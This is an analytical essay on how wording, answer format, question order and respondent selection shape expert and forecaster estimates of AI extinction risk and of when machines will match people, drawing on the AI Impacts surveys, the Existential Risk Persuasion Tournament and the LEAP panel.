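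The 9% for an extremely bad outcome given HLMI should be higher than the 16.2% from the broad extinction question. It assumes that HLMI, the most dangerous technology, arrives, and it covers other extremely bad outcomes besides extinction. By the weighted-average test, a person who gives 9% with HLMI and 16.2% overall must think AI is more likely to cause extinction if HLMI never exists, which hardly anyone can believe. Averaging across people can't explain the gap, because if everyone's conditional answer were at least as high as their unconditional one, the average conditional answer would also be at least as high as the average unconditional one. The gap also can't come from comparing different people, since almost everyone who answered the extinction questions also answered the HLMI question.

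Grace and colleagues describe the answers to the two kinds of question as close, and suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or something similar. The medians are consistent with this, as both are 5%. However, only 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of 10% or more, compared with 47% for the broad extinction question.

The number of options could have produced a gap of this size. Someone who splits probability evenly gives each outcome 20% when there are five, and 50% when the only options are extinction and no extinction. In the simple model of partition dependence used earlier, a weight of 0.24 on equal shares would turn an underlying belief of 5.5% into 9% on the first question and 16.2% on the second. The decision analysts' answers implied nearly the same weight. As before, this weight can't apply to everyone,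 since the typical researcher answered only 5%. The gap would have to come from a minority who answered near 50% because they had no idea.

People may also have counted some kinds of disempowerment as "on balance bad", an option the extinction questions didn't offer. They answered the extinction question after other questions about what might go wrong, which could have raised their estimates.

The earlier surveys help to choose among these explanations.

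| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad", assuming HLMI: median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| "Extremely bad", assuming HLMI: mean | not given | 14% | 9% |
| Future AI advances: median, mean | not asked | 5%, 15.7% | 5%, 16.2% |
| Inability to control: median, mean | not asked | 10%, 20.5% | 10%, 19.4% |
| Within 100 years: median, mean | not asked | not asked | 5%, 14.4% |

In 2022 the five-way question had a mean of 14%, slightly below the 15.7% for extinction. It offered the same five options in 2023, so the options alone are unlikely to explain that year's much larger gap. A real change of opinion is also a poor explanation, because answers to the extinction questions barely changed. The 2023 survey included four additional venues, but Grace and colleagues found that people from the old and new venues held similar views. AI Impacts notes that it changed the order and flow of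 the questions between surveys, so question order is a good candidate explanation, though unconfirmed. AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so anyone could count how many respondents gave extinction a higher probability than they gave all extremely bad outcomes combined.

The answers also varied more than the stable medians show. The median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there. Grace and colleagues report that when a different team asked AI researchers the five-way question in 2019, the median for "extremely bad" was 2%.

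Another round with the same questions would help to show whether 2022 or 2023 was the exception. AI Impacts ran one in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results as of December 2026. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that the 2024 results should be out soon. AI Impacts still described them as "coming soon" after the 2023 paper appeared in a journal that October.

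In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The questions differ too much for a comparison to show whether researchers changed their minds, and neither result is a probability of extinction.

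### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The mean answers to AI Impacts' four questions range from 9% to 19.4%, a factor of about two. Karger and colleagues, who ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, found a much larger effect among the public. College graduates who answered in percentages gave AI a median 5% chance of causing human extinction. Others first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

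The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so the comparison doesn't show which change mattered more. The examples may have suggested that an answer should be in the hundreds of thousands or millions. The odds format also makes tiny probabilities easier to write down, since 15,000,000 is more natural to type than 0.0000067%.

If AI researchers respond in the same way, their 5% might stand for something closer to zero. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. A researcher who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would enter 0 or 1 rather than 5. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are even less likely to stand for a minuscule number. Grace also knew of only one experiment with this result, and notes that answers given in odds might not be more reliable than percentages. Grace concedes that many of the researchers'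 answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median.

The argument about typing 0 or 1 is weak because the college graduates could also have typed 0 or 1, and their median was 5%, the same as the researchers'. Presumably most of the graduates had no settled number in mind, and each version of the question led them to a different one. If so, Grace is right that 5% isn't a garbled version of 1 in 15 million, but it doesn't measure a firm belief either.

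Grace's last reason is that people who have thought a lot about the subject must have come across other examples of rare events. If such examples drastically lowered people's estimates, these researchers should give lower numbers than their colleagues. They don't. Grace and colleagues report a median of 9% on the extinction questions for those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and 5% for those who had thought about them little or very little. But worried people probably think about the subject more in the first place, which Grace and colleagues acknowledge. (They also report that 71% of the more thoughtful group put more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome. This can't be right if that group's median was 5%, as another of their tables has it.)

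Researchers' training in statistics may make them less sensitive to the response format, and the estimates of physicians and forecasters in the laboratory studies shifted by factors of two or three rather than hundreds of thousands. But the AI Impacts survey had no version that asked for odds. All three of its wordings asked for a percentage, so comparing them shows how stable the answers are within that format but leaves open how much the format itself contributes.

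### Who answered

Critics of the survey more often object to who took part than to the wording. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the 85% who didn't respond might have given much lower answers. This would affect the overall level of the estimates but couldn't create the differences between the three wordings, because AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to them. Nonrespondents might still have reacted to the wordings differently.

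AI Impacts tried to keep opinions from influencing who took part by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end. Grace calculates that if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least concerned, the median would still be 5%. Another 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and extinction was not mentioned until the third.

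Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to take part than average, and respondents who had studied there gave extinction a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. Correcting for the lower participation from Asia would therefore raise the estimates. Giving more weight to experienced researchers would lower them slightly, since 48% of those with at least 20 years in their field put 5% or more on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 58% of all respondents.

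The most persuasive check is that respondents who had thought little or not at all about smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5%. They are unlikely to have joined the survey to raise the alarm, so it is hard to attribute the 5% to campaigners. This doesn't show what non-respondents believe, and AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more willing to take part and that some people stay away because of their opinions.

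### An audience at Harvard

Self-selection is a much bigger problem in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed a Harvard audience in March 2026 before and after a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. The speaker, Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, is also one of the paper's two authors.

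Adding the clause that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention" to AI Impacts' broad wording makes the question conditional. Anyone who expects governments to reduce the risk should give a higher answer to this version than to the original. The effect of the added clause cannot be isolated, because nobody in the audience saw the original wording.

The answer format may also have mattered. People chose among seven ranges: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. The AI researchers' median of 5% lies on the border between the lowest two, so the other five ranges are well above it. If the audience had spread itself evenly over the seven ranges, its median would have been in the 40–60% range, its mean would have been 50% (using the middle of each range), and 57% would have chosen a range starting at 40% or higher. Before the talk, the actual audience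 had the same median range and the same 57%, with a mean of 50.5%.

Despite the agreement, people don't appear to have ticked ranges at random, since 61% chose the same range again afterward, compared with the roughly 14% that random ticking would have produced. But these figures could come from an audience with strong and varied opinions or from one taking its cue from the scale. A version with more ranges below 5% would help distinguish the two.

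The ranges also exaggerate how far the audience moved. After the talk, the median was in the 60–80% range, which looks like a jump of 20 points, but the mean rose by only about six points, to 56.9%. As with the researchers' jump from 5% to 10%, a fairly small shift in opinion moved the median across a boundary between answers.

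## Asking for a probability by a given year or a year for a given probability

AI Impacts has never asked researchers to name a date for extinction, but it has asked them in two formats when machines will match people. In its 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, it randomly assigned each respondent to one format for the whole survey. It asked half of them how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90% (fixed-probability questions), and the other half how likely the milestone was within 10, 20 and 50 years (fixed-year questions). Each person supplied three points on a curve, and by the same-curve test the two halves should have traced much the same curve.

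Published accounts differ on which years the 2016 survey offered respondents. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) lists 10, 25 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists 20 years instead of 25, and for HLMI it lists 40 instead of 50 because of a typing error in the survey. Later surveys repeated the error to keep their results comparable. The 2023 question about HLMI therefore offered 10, 20 and 40 years, while the questions about jobs and narrower tasks offered 10, 20 and 50. The error does little harm because the analysis pairs each answer with the year the respondent saw.

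### Seventeen years or thirty-four

The 17-year and 34-year figures for HLMI in 2023 come from curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to 875 fixed-probability answers and 837 fixed-year answers. The gap is just as clear in the raw medians reported in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of the data (Adamczewski, 2024).

| 2023 medians | Years until the chance is 10%, 50%, 90% | Chance within 10 years, 20 years and the last date offered |
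|---|---|---|
| HLMI (every task) | 5, 20, 50 | 10%, 30%, 50% (40 years) |
| Every occupation | 40, 70, 100 | 0%, 2%, 10% (50 years) |

Half of the respondents were given probabilities and asked to name years. Their typical answer put a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 5 years away and a 50% chance 20 years away. The other half were given years and asked for probabilities, and their typical answer reached 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40, twice as long in both cases. For automation of the retail salesperson's job, the median answer in the fixed-year group was a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of the fixed-probability group put the 50% chance in that year or earlier.

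Whether respondents were asked for a probability or a year made more difference than some well-known disagreements between groups. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than everyone else. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, 14 years later than the experts' median of 2046, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*.

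The 2016 survey was much smaller, so its estimate of the effect is less precise. A regression by Grace and colleagues implies that fixed-probability questions shortened the expected wait for HLMI by about 29%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 49%. But the 2016 medians suggest where the effect is largest. In several cases, the fixed-probability group named a year that the fixed-year group was asked about. The table shows four of these cases.

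| 2016 milestone | Fixed-probability median | Fixed-year median for the same date |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 50% in 10 years | 50% |
| HLMI | 50% in 40 years | 30% |
| AI researcher | 50% in 50 years | 10% |
| Every occupation | 10% in 50 years | 3% |

AI Impacts overstates slightly when it says the fixed-year format produces later dates for everything. The two halves agreed on truck drivers at 10 years, though at 20 years one half said 90% and the other 75%. Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, checked ten of the survey's narrower tasks at the 10-year mark. The fixed-year answers were later for five, equal for three and earlier for two. One of the five was writing a top-40 pop song, which had a 50% chance within 10 years in one format and 27.5% in the other. So the formats roughly agree on things people expect within a decade, but differ widely on things they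 expect in half a century. Only a few dozen people answered some of these questions, but if the pattern holds, it casts doubt on forecasts of extinction.

### From three answers to one curve

A headline such as "50% by 2047" requires two further steps. Nobody was asked about 2047, and the two halves of the sample answered different questions, so AI Impacts first turns each person's three answers into a complete curve. It uses the gamma distribution, for which the chance that the milestone has arrived by time t is

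F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) x^(k−1) e^(−x) dx.

The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total chance 100%. The hazard is constant when k = 1, but starts near zero and rises when k is larger. For each respondent, AI Impacts searches numerically for the k and θ that minimize the sum of (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², where pᵢ and tᵢ are the three probabilities and times. It then averages everyone's curves year by year.

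This method fits the typical fixed-probability answers for HLMI well. A curve with k = 1.5 and θ = 16.9 years gives 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50. Some other answers fit poorly, because a curve with two parameters can't pass through every set of three points. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. This is partly because squared error counts a miss of five percentage points near 99% the same as one near 50%. Adamczewski informally estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor.

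Adamczewski tried to correct the poor fits by using a different measure of error, then several other families of curves, including a flexible kind that passes through all three points exactly. The combined forecast barely changed, presumably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

Using the median of the curves instead of the mean changes the results more, mostly in the early and late years, while the year for 50% stays about the same. In the early years, most researchers give HLMI a low chance and a few give it a high one, so the mean is above the median. Decades later, most are nearly certain of it but a few still give it a much lower chance, so the mean is below the median. With the mean, the chance that machines can do every occupation doesn't reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement.

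A third way of pooling, the geometric mean of odds, would give more weight to people who are nearly certain. Suppose two forecasters say 1% and 10%. If the first says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. This difference could matter a great deal for extinction, where some people's answers are hundreds of times smaller than others'. But Adamczewski couldn't use the geometric mean of odds for the survey, because many researchers answered 0% or 100%, and a single answer of exactly 0% makes the pooled result zero.

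The gap between the formats exists before anyone fits a curve, but pooling the answers hides it. If AI Impacts had used only fixed-probability questions in 2023, its date for HLMI would have been 2040. With only fixed-year questions, it would have been 2057. The published date of 2047 falls between them because it pools answers from two groups that should have agreed.

### Every task or every occupation

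The other large gap in these surveys is between forecasts for two descriptions of the milestone. A separate set of respondents forecast the full automation of labor, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave full automation a 50% chance by 2116, compared with 2047 for HLMI. The gap also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

The two dates are in the wrong order. Machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so full automation can't come after HLMI. Someone who gives HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years must give full automation at least a 50% chance within 50 years, but the typical answer for full automation was 10%.

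Grace and colleagues hesitate to call this a pure framing effect, because the questions differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". This condition should make its answers somewhat higher. By the weighted-average test, though, even if a disruption ruled out automation altogether, a probability of 10% overall and 50% without a disruption would require an 80% chance of disruption, which few AI researchers can have believed.

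The order of questions looks like a better explanation. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, respondents did the same for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. In 2016, the median estimate for a 50% chance of automation was 100 years for that last occupation and 90 years for all occupations, the question that came immediately afterwards. Respondents seem to have carried over their number for the hardest job they could think of. Those who went straight to the HLMI question had not been asked to think of such a job. AI Impacts could check this explanation by asking a random half of respondents the same sequence of job questions before the HLMI question.

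Adamczewski treats tasks and occupations as two framings of one question and pools them with equal weight, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. One could object that respondents have no settled opinion to report if their answers depend this much on wording. Adamczewski replies that AI Impacts already pools the two answer formats, and that readers will otherwise pick whichever date suits them. There is some evidence of such selective reporting, since of 20 articles citing the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates and 13 gave neither.

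### Why the formats disagree

Psychologists had found similar discrepancies long before. In 1999, Peter Juslin, Pia Wennerholm and Henrik Olsson described what they called format dependence, meaning that people can look overconfident or well calibrated depending on how they have to express their uncertainty. *Subjective probability intervals* describes two experiments in which people were overconfident when they produced ranges that they thought would contain an unknown quantity. The bias almost disappeared when they judged the probability that those same ranges contained it. According to a dissertation by Haran, ranges that people are 90% sure of typically contain the right answer about half the time.

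*Subjective probability intervals* offers a tentative explanation. People recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative. The share of a small sample that falls within a given range is a fair estimate of the true share, so the probabilities people judge are about right. But a small sample tends to be less spread out than the full set of cases, so the ranges people produce are too narrow.

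Narrow ranges alone can't explain AI Impacts' result. If people who name years give ranges that are too narrow, their 10% year should be too late and their 90% year too early. But the 2023 respondents who named years gave earlier dates across the whole curve. They put the 10% point at 5 years, while those who gave probabilities put it at 10.

Some of the shift may come from people misreading the fixed-year question. In 2023 AI Impacts discarded answers from 206 participants whose probabilities fell over time, which is impossible if each probability covers the whole period from now. Some of them had probably read "within 20 years" as "between 10 and 20 years from now". Someone who thinks the chance is 15% in the first decade, 20% in the second and 25% in the following two decades combined should answer 15%, 35% and 60%. With that misreading they would answer 15%, 20% and 25%, and because those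 numbers rise, they would not be discarded. But the misreading wouldn't affect the 10-year answer, where the two question formats already give different results. The curve through the typical fixed-probability answers gives HLMI a 24% chance within 10 years, while the typical fixed-year answer was 10%.

People may also adjust too little from an obvious starting point. Someone asked for a year might start from today and move forward, and someone asked for a probability might start from zero and move up. If both stop too soon, the years will be too early and the probabilities too low, as in the surveys. The error should also grow with distance, as it did in 2016. If this explanation is right, researchers' actual beliefs lie somewhere between the answers they give in the two formats, which would justify averaging them. The explanation is a conjecture, and no experiment on AI forecasts has tested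 it directly.

A further possibility is that people who name years forget that the event may never happen. Anyone who thinks HLMI has less than a 90% chance of ever arriving should answer "never" when asked for the 90% year. AI Impacts recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the mean answer was about 457,000 years, so at most one person in 200 can have answered "never". If the rest of the year-naming group treated HLMI as certain to come eventually, while the fixed-year group allowed a 40% chance that it never would, the first group's curve can be compared with the second's by scaling it down to 60% of its height. This gives 15% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 48% within 40, compared with the fixed-year group's medians of 10%, 30% and 50%. In 2016, the medians at 40 years were 50% for the year-naming group and 30% for the fixed-year group, which implies the same 60% scaling.

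This simple idea fits surprisingly well, but it fails for the job of AI researcher. The 2016 medians for that job at 50 years were 50% and 10%, which would imply only a 20% chance that machines ever do it. HLMI includes that job, so its chance of ever arriving can't be three times as high. Perhaps part of the gap arises because respondents forget about "never", and the rest because they adjust too little. Asking one extra question, whether HLMI will ever exist, would show how much of the gap forgetting about "never" could explain.

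### Asking whether, and then when

A two-step timing question first asks how likely an event is, then asks when it will happen if it does. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put such a question to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Panelists first gave the probability that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then assumed that this will happen and estimated when.

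In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert's first answer is 80%. Assuming that AGI does arrive, the experts put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 or earlier and 75% on 2065 or earlier. If p is the first answer and G(T) is the curve from the second, the unconditional probability by year T is

F(T) = p × G(T).

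So the experts' answers imply a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. To find when the unconditional chance reaches 50%, we need the year in which G reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, so if the chance grows steadily between them, the answer is about 2057. (As before, these are products of medians.)

The institute's heading mentions "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which a hurried reader will take to mean even odds by 2050. The error is only seven years here because most experts think AGI will probably arrive. It grows as p falls. If p were 60%, the unconditional median would be the year in which G reaches 83%. If p were below 50%, there would be no unconditional median before 2100, but the second question would still produce a plausible-looking date. The superforecasters' answers were 80% and 2047, so 2047 is also too early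 if read as an unconditional median.

The 80% is also a forecast of the panel's opinion, which could lag behind the technology. Someone might be sure that AGI will come in 2045 and still expect the panel to argue about it until 2050. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses an earlier question where a similar distinction mattered. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would one day describe AI progress as rapid, but its report presented the answers as the probability that progress would be rapid. These can be very different numbers. If everyone expects 25% of the panel to choose "rapid", they may all think it very unlikely that a majority will. The AGI question avoids that particular error because it asks for a probability.

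The Forecasting Research Institute used the same format for the smaller AI disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought such an event 62% likely by 2050, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Assuming it happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives the experts an unconditional chance of about 16% by 2031 and the 31% by 2035 calculated earlier. The institute doesn't report an upper quartile, so the unconditional median year could be anywhere between 2035 and 2050.

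The experts' conditional median of 2035 is consistent with a steady risk, so it does not necessarily mean that they expect the danger to be concentrated in the next few years. A constant hazard of about 4% a year from mid-2026 adds up to a 62% chance of the event by the end of 2050. Of the futures in which the event occurs by then, a quarter have it by late 2030 and half by about the end of 2035, which almost exactly matches the experts' answers. When a question assumes that an event happens before a deadline, a steady risk produces early dates because the event can first occur in a later year only if it has not already occurred.

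### Which format is more accurate

Nobody knows which format gives better forecasts of advanced AI. Grace and colleagues found "no clear guidance" in forecasting research, so they gave the two formats equal weight.

The most direct laboratory comparison slightly favours fixing the value, which is equivalent to fixing the year. In *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods*, Abbas, Budescu and colleagues (2008) had people describe their uncertainty about a quantity in two ways. In one, a probability wheel, a disc with a coloured sector of known size, displayed a fixed probability, and people found the matching value. In the other, the value was fixed and people found the matching probability. Fixed values were a little more accurate and precise, produced fewer answers that ran in the wrong order, and took slightly less time. Most participants also preferred them. However, some newer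 forecasting experiments have found fixed probabilities more reliable, and none of this work concerned events that may be a century away or may never happen.

In early 2023, Levermore scored the 2016 survey's fixed-probability medians for 32 narrow AI tasks. The researchers surveyed had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and Levermore judged that ten were. Their Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and what happened (1 or 0), was 0.21. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The score would have worsened to about 0.27 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner.

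This is mild evidence in favour of the fixed-probability answers, at least for tasks that seemed a few years off. But Levermore's judgments of which tasks were feasible were partly subjective, and the analysis stretched the fixed-probability answers instead of scoring the fixed-year ones. Levermore couldn't score those because the earliest date they covered was still three years away.

That date passed in mid-2026, so anyone can now score both random halves of the 2016 sample on the same 32 tasks. This would be the fairest comparison so far, but not a decisive one, because all 32 tasks depend on the same decade of AI progress. If that progress was faster than researchers expected, the format that produces earlier dates will score better, whether or not it better captures what people believe.

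### How the format reaches catastrophe estimates

AI Impacts used both formats for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), narrower tasks and occupations, but not for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute describes one format per question for its 2026 panel. No experiment seems to have randomized the format for catastrophe itself, so the size of the format's effect on those estimates is unknown. Such an experiment would need to use low probabilities. Researchers could ask one random group when the chance of catastrophe reaches 1%, and another for the chance within 10, 25 and 50 years.

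The format can still affect a catastrophe estimate indirectly, because many people arrive at one by combining a date for advanced AI with a risk once it exists. Suppose that HLMI arrives with a constant hazard and a median wait of m years. Suppose also that its arrival carries a 5% risk of immediate catastrophe, whatever the date, and that there is no risk from AI before then. The chance of catastrophe within T years is

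5% × (1 − 2^(−T/m)).

The table applies this to the two formats' medians for HLMI, and to the 93-year median for full automation.

| Median wait | Catastrophe within 10 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 years (HLMI, fixed-probability) | 1.7% | 4.3% | 4.9% |
| 34 years (HLMI, fixed-year) | 0.9% | 3.2% | 4.3% |
| 93 years (every occupation, both formats) | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.6% |

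Everyone in the example agrees on how dangerous HLMI is, but the answer format nearly doubles the estimated risk over ten years. Over a century, it changes the estimate by about an eighth, so people arguing about extinction by 2100 can mostly ignore it. In arguments about the next decade, the format matters, and the description of the milestone matters even more, since the highest and lowest ten-year figures differ by a factor of more than four.

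Assuming a constant hazard probably understates the problem over short periods. That assumption gives HLMI a 33% chance of arriving within 10 years if the median wait is 17 years and an 18% chance if it is 34. Each is well above the typical researcher's figure for that format, which is 24% from the fixed-probability curve and 10% from the fixed-year answers. With those lower figures, the ten-year risk of catastrophe is 1.2% in the fixed-probability format and 0.5% in the fixed-year format, a factor of 2.4.

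## Forecasts by the same people for several dates

AI Impacts asked its extinction question either with a 100-year limit or with no limit. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100 together. They had spent months on the subject, and their answers show how they spread the risk over the century.

### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants forecast from June to October 2022 and finished a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over four stages, they wrote down forecasts and reasons and revised both while working in teams. The organizers gave prizes for explanations that helped other people forecast better.

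Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither experts nor superforecasters changed the other side's views much through discussion over four months. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' answers about the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among the handful of AI experts grew by 35%. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, thought the participants had spread their arguments too thinly over 59 questions. In an account quoted in *the extinction tournament*, he also recalls meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though each participant dealt with only a small fraction of the others.

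Most tournaments pay people once the outcome is known, but forecasters can't wait until 2100 for a prize or collect one after human extinction. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. For dates after 2030, the organizers therefore used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a probability and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual answers.

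Someone who put extinction from AI at 20% could score very well by predicting that superforecasters would say 0.4% and experts 3%. The method rewards a person's own forecast only indirectly, on the theory that people who can predict the judgments of careful forecasters have also weighed the evidence well. Hadshar says there is evidence that people who are good at predicting others' judgments also forecast short-range events more accurately, but that it is unclear whether the link holds over decades.

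### How the gap changes with the date

The table gives the median answers of 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. Catastrophe and extinction have the same definitions as before.

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
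| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |

Every row of probabilities passes the date test. The superforecasters' probability of catastrophe is 213 times as high for 2100 as for 2030, and the experts' is 34 times as high. A constant yearly risk would make the later figure about ten times the earlier one, so both groups expect the yearly risk to grow. The regular forecasters who hardly changed their answer about Assad when the window doubled implied that the risk would fall over time.

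How divided the two groups look also depends on the date and on whether the gap is given as a ratio or in percentage points, so a writer can use accurate figures to stress either agreement or disagreement. For 2030, their probabilities of catastrophe differ by a factor of 35 but by only 0.34 percentage points. For 2100, they differ by a factor of less than six but by almost 10 percentage points.

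Much of the narrowing in the ratio could come from a disagreement about timing. The forecasters also estimated the probability that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, would affirm by each date that AGI exists. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the median forecasts. If the groups agreed about how dangerous AGI is and differed only about when it will come, the ratios for catastrophe would match those for AGI.

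| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI, superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| AGI, AI experts | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Ratio for AGI | 9 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Ratio for catastrophe | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe ratio divided by AGI ratio | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Dividing one ratio by the other gives roughly the same number for every date. The experts seem to think AGI is about four times as dangerous as the superforecasters do, and the rest of the difference between their forecasts comes from the experts expecting AGI sooner. This calculation is rough, because only five AI experts answered the question about AGI and because AI could cause a catastrophe without AGI. It also works less well for extinction, where the result falls from 22 for 2030 to 7 for 2100, perhaps because the superforecasters think even a hostile AGI would need decades to kill everyone.

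Another possibility is that the superforecasters meant only "extremely unlikely" by one in a million, their median for extinction by 2030. A median of one in 100,000 would have made the ratio 20 instead of 200. Morris, who wrote with the institute about the tournament's unanswered questions, warns that people tend to treat tiny probabilities as zero until someone asks them to think about the event, and then overestimate them. The institute has since been looking for better ways to elicit such numbers, for example by asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

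The answers for 2100 also varied enormously. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that seven of 163 forecasters, six of them superforecasters, put the chance of extinction from AI by then at exactly zero. Grilo calls such answers unreasonable but supposes they stand for an astronomically low number. Without the zeros, Grilo's yearly figures imply that the middle 90% of answers ran from about one in a million to 37%. Disagreement within the groups was thus far larger than the eightfold gap between their medians.

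People with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates, and among the AI experts the difference was greatest for the nearest date. The five top-scoring AI experts had a median of 0.03% for catastrophe by 2030, about a twelfth of the figure for AI experts as a whole. Their median for 2100 was 3%, a quarter of the whole group's. Five people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the scores may reflect familiarity with other forecasters more than foresight. Hadshar notes that superforecasters beat experts at reciprocal scoring only because they predicted other superforecasters better, and superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

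### Three dates side by side

A person who has given 1% for 2030 can see that the number for 2050 shouldn't be lower. Someone asked only about 2050 has no earlier number to compare with, and may imagine the same scenario and give the same answer as a person asked about 2030. Asking separate groups about each date, as in the Assad experiment, is therefore a harder test of whether people take the date into account.

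Asking about several dates side by side may also exaggerate the effect of the horizon. Forecasters who see three boxes may assume that the organizers want three different numbers, even if they have no clear view of how the risk develops. The tournament's data can't show what participants would have said if asked only about 2050. A future tournament could test this by showing all three dates to some people and a single date, chosen at random, to the rest.

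Something close to this happened by accident in a survey that many participants filled in between November 2022 and February 2023, after the tournament ended. One question was about the chance of "transformative AI" by 2070, which the organizers defined as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Another, which didn't mention AI, was about the chance that world output would ever grow that much by 2100.

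| Median answer | "Transformative AI" by 2070 | The same growth by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts (58) | 16% | 10% |
| AI experts (23) | 15% | 5% |

The definition of transformative AI doesn't require AI to cause the growth, so both questions describe the same event, and the second allows 30 more years for it. Yet all three medians are lower for the later date. If the same people answered both questions, as the matching numbers suggest, some of them must have failed the date test by giving the later date a lower probability. The superforecasters' median fell slightly, while the AI experts' median fell by two-thirds.

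The label probably caused the inconsistency. "Transformative AI" brings to mind what advanced machines could do, while a bare question about world output brings to mind economic history, in which growth has never come close to 15%. For the same reason, people judged Tversky and Kahneman's flood more likely when the question said an earthquake caused it. The result shows that experts can fail the date test when the dates are in separate questions, even though the medians in the main tournament pass it. It doesn't show that people ignore dates, because the label changed along with the date.

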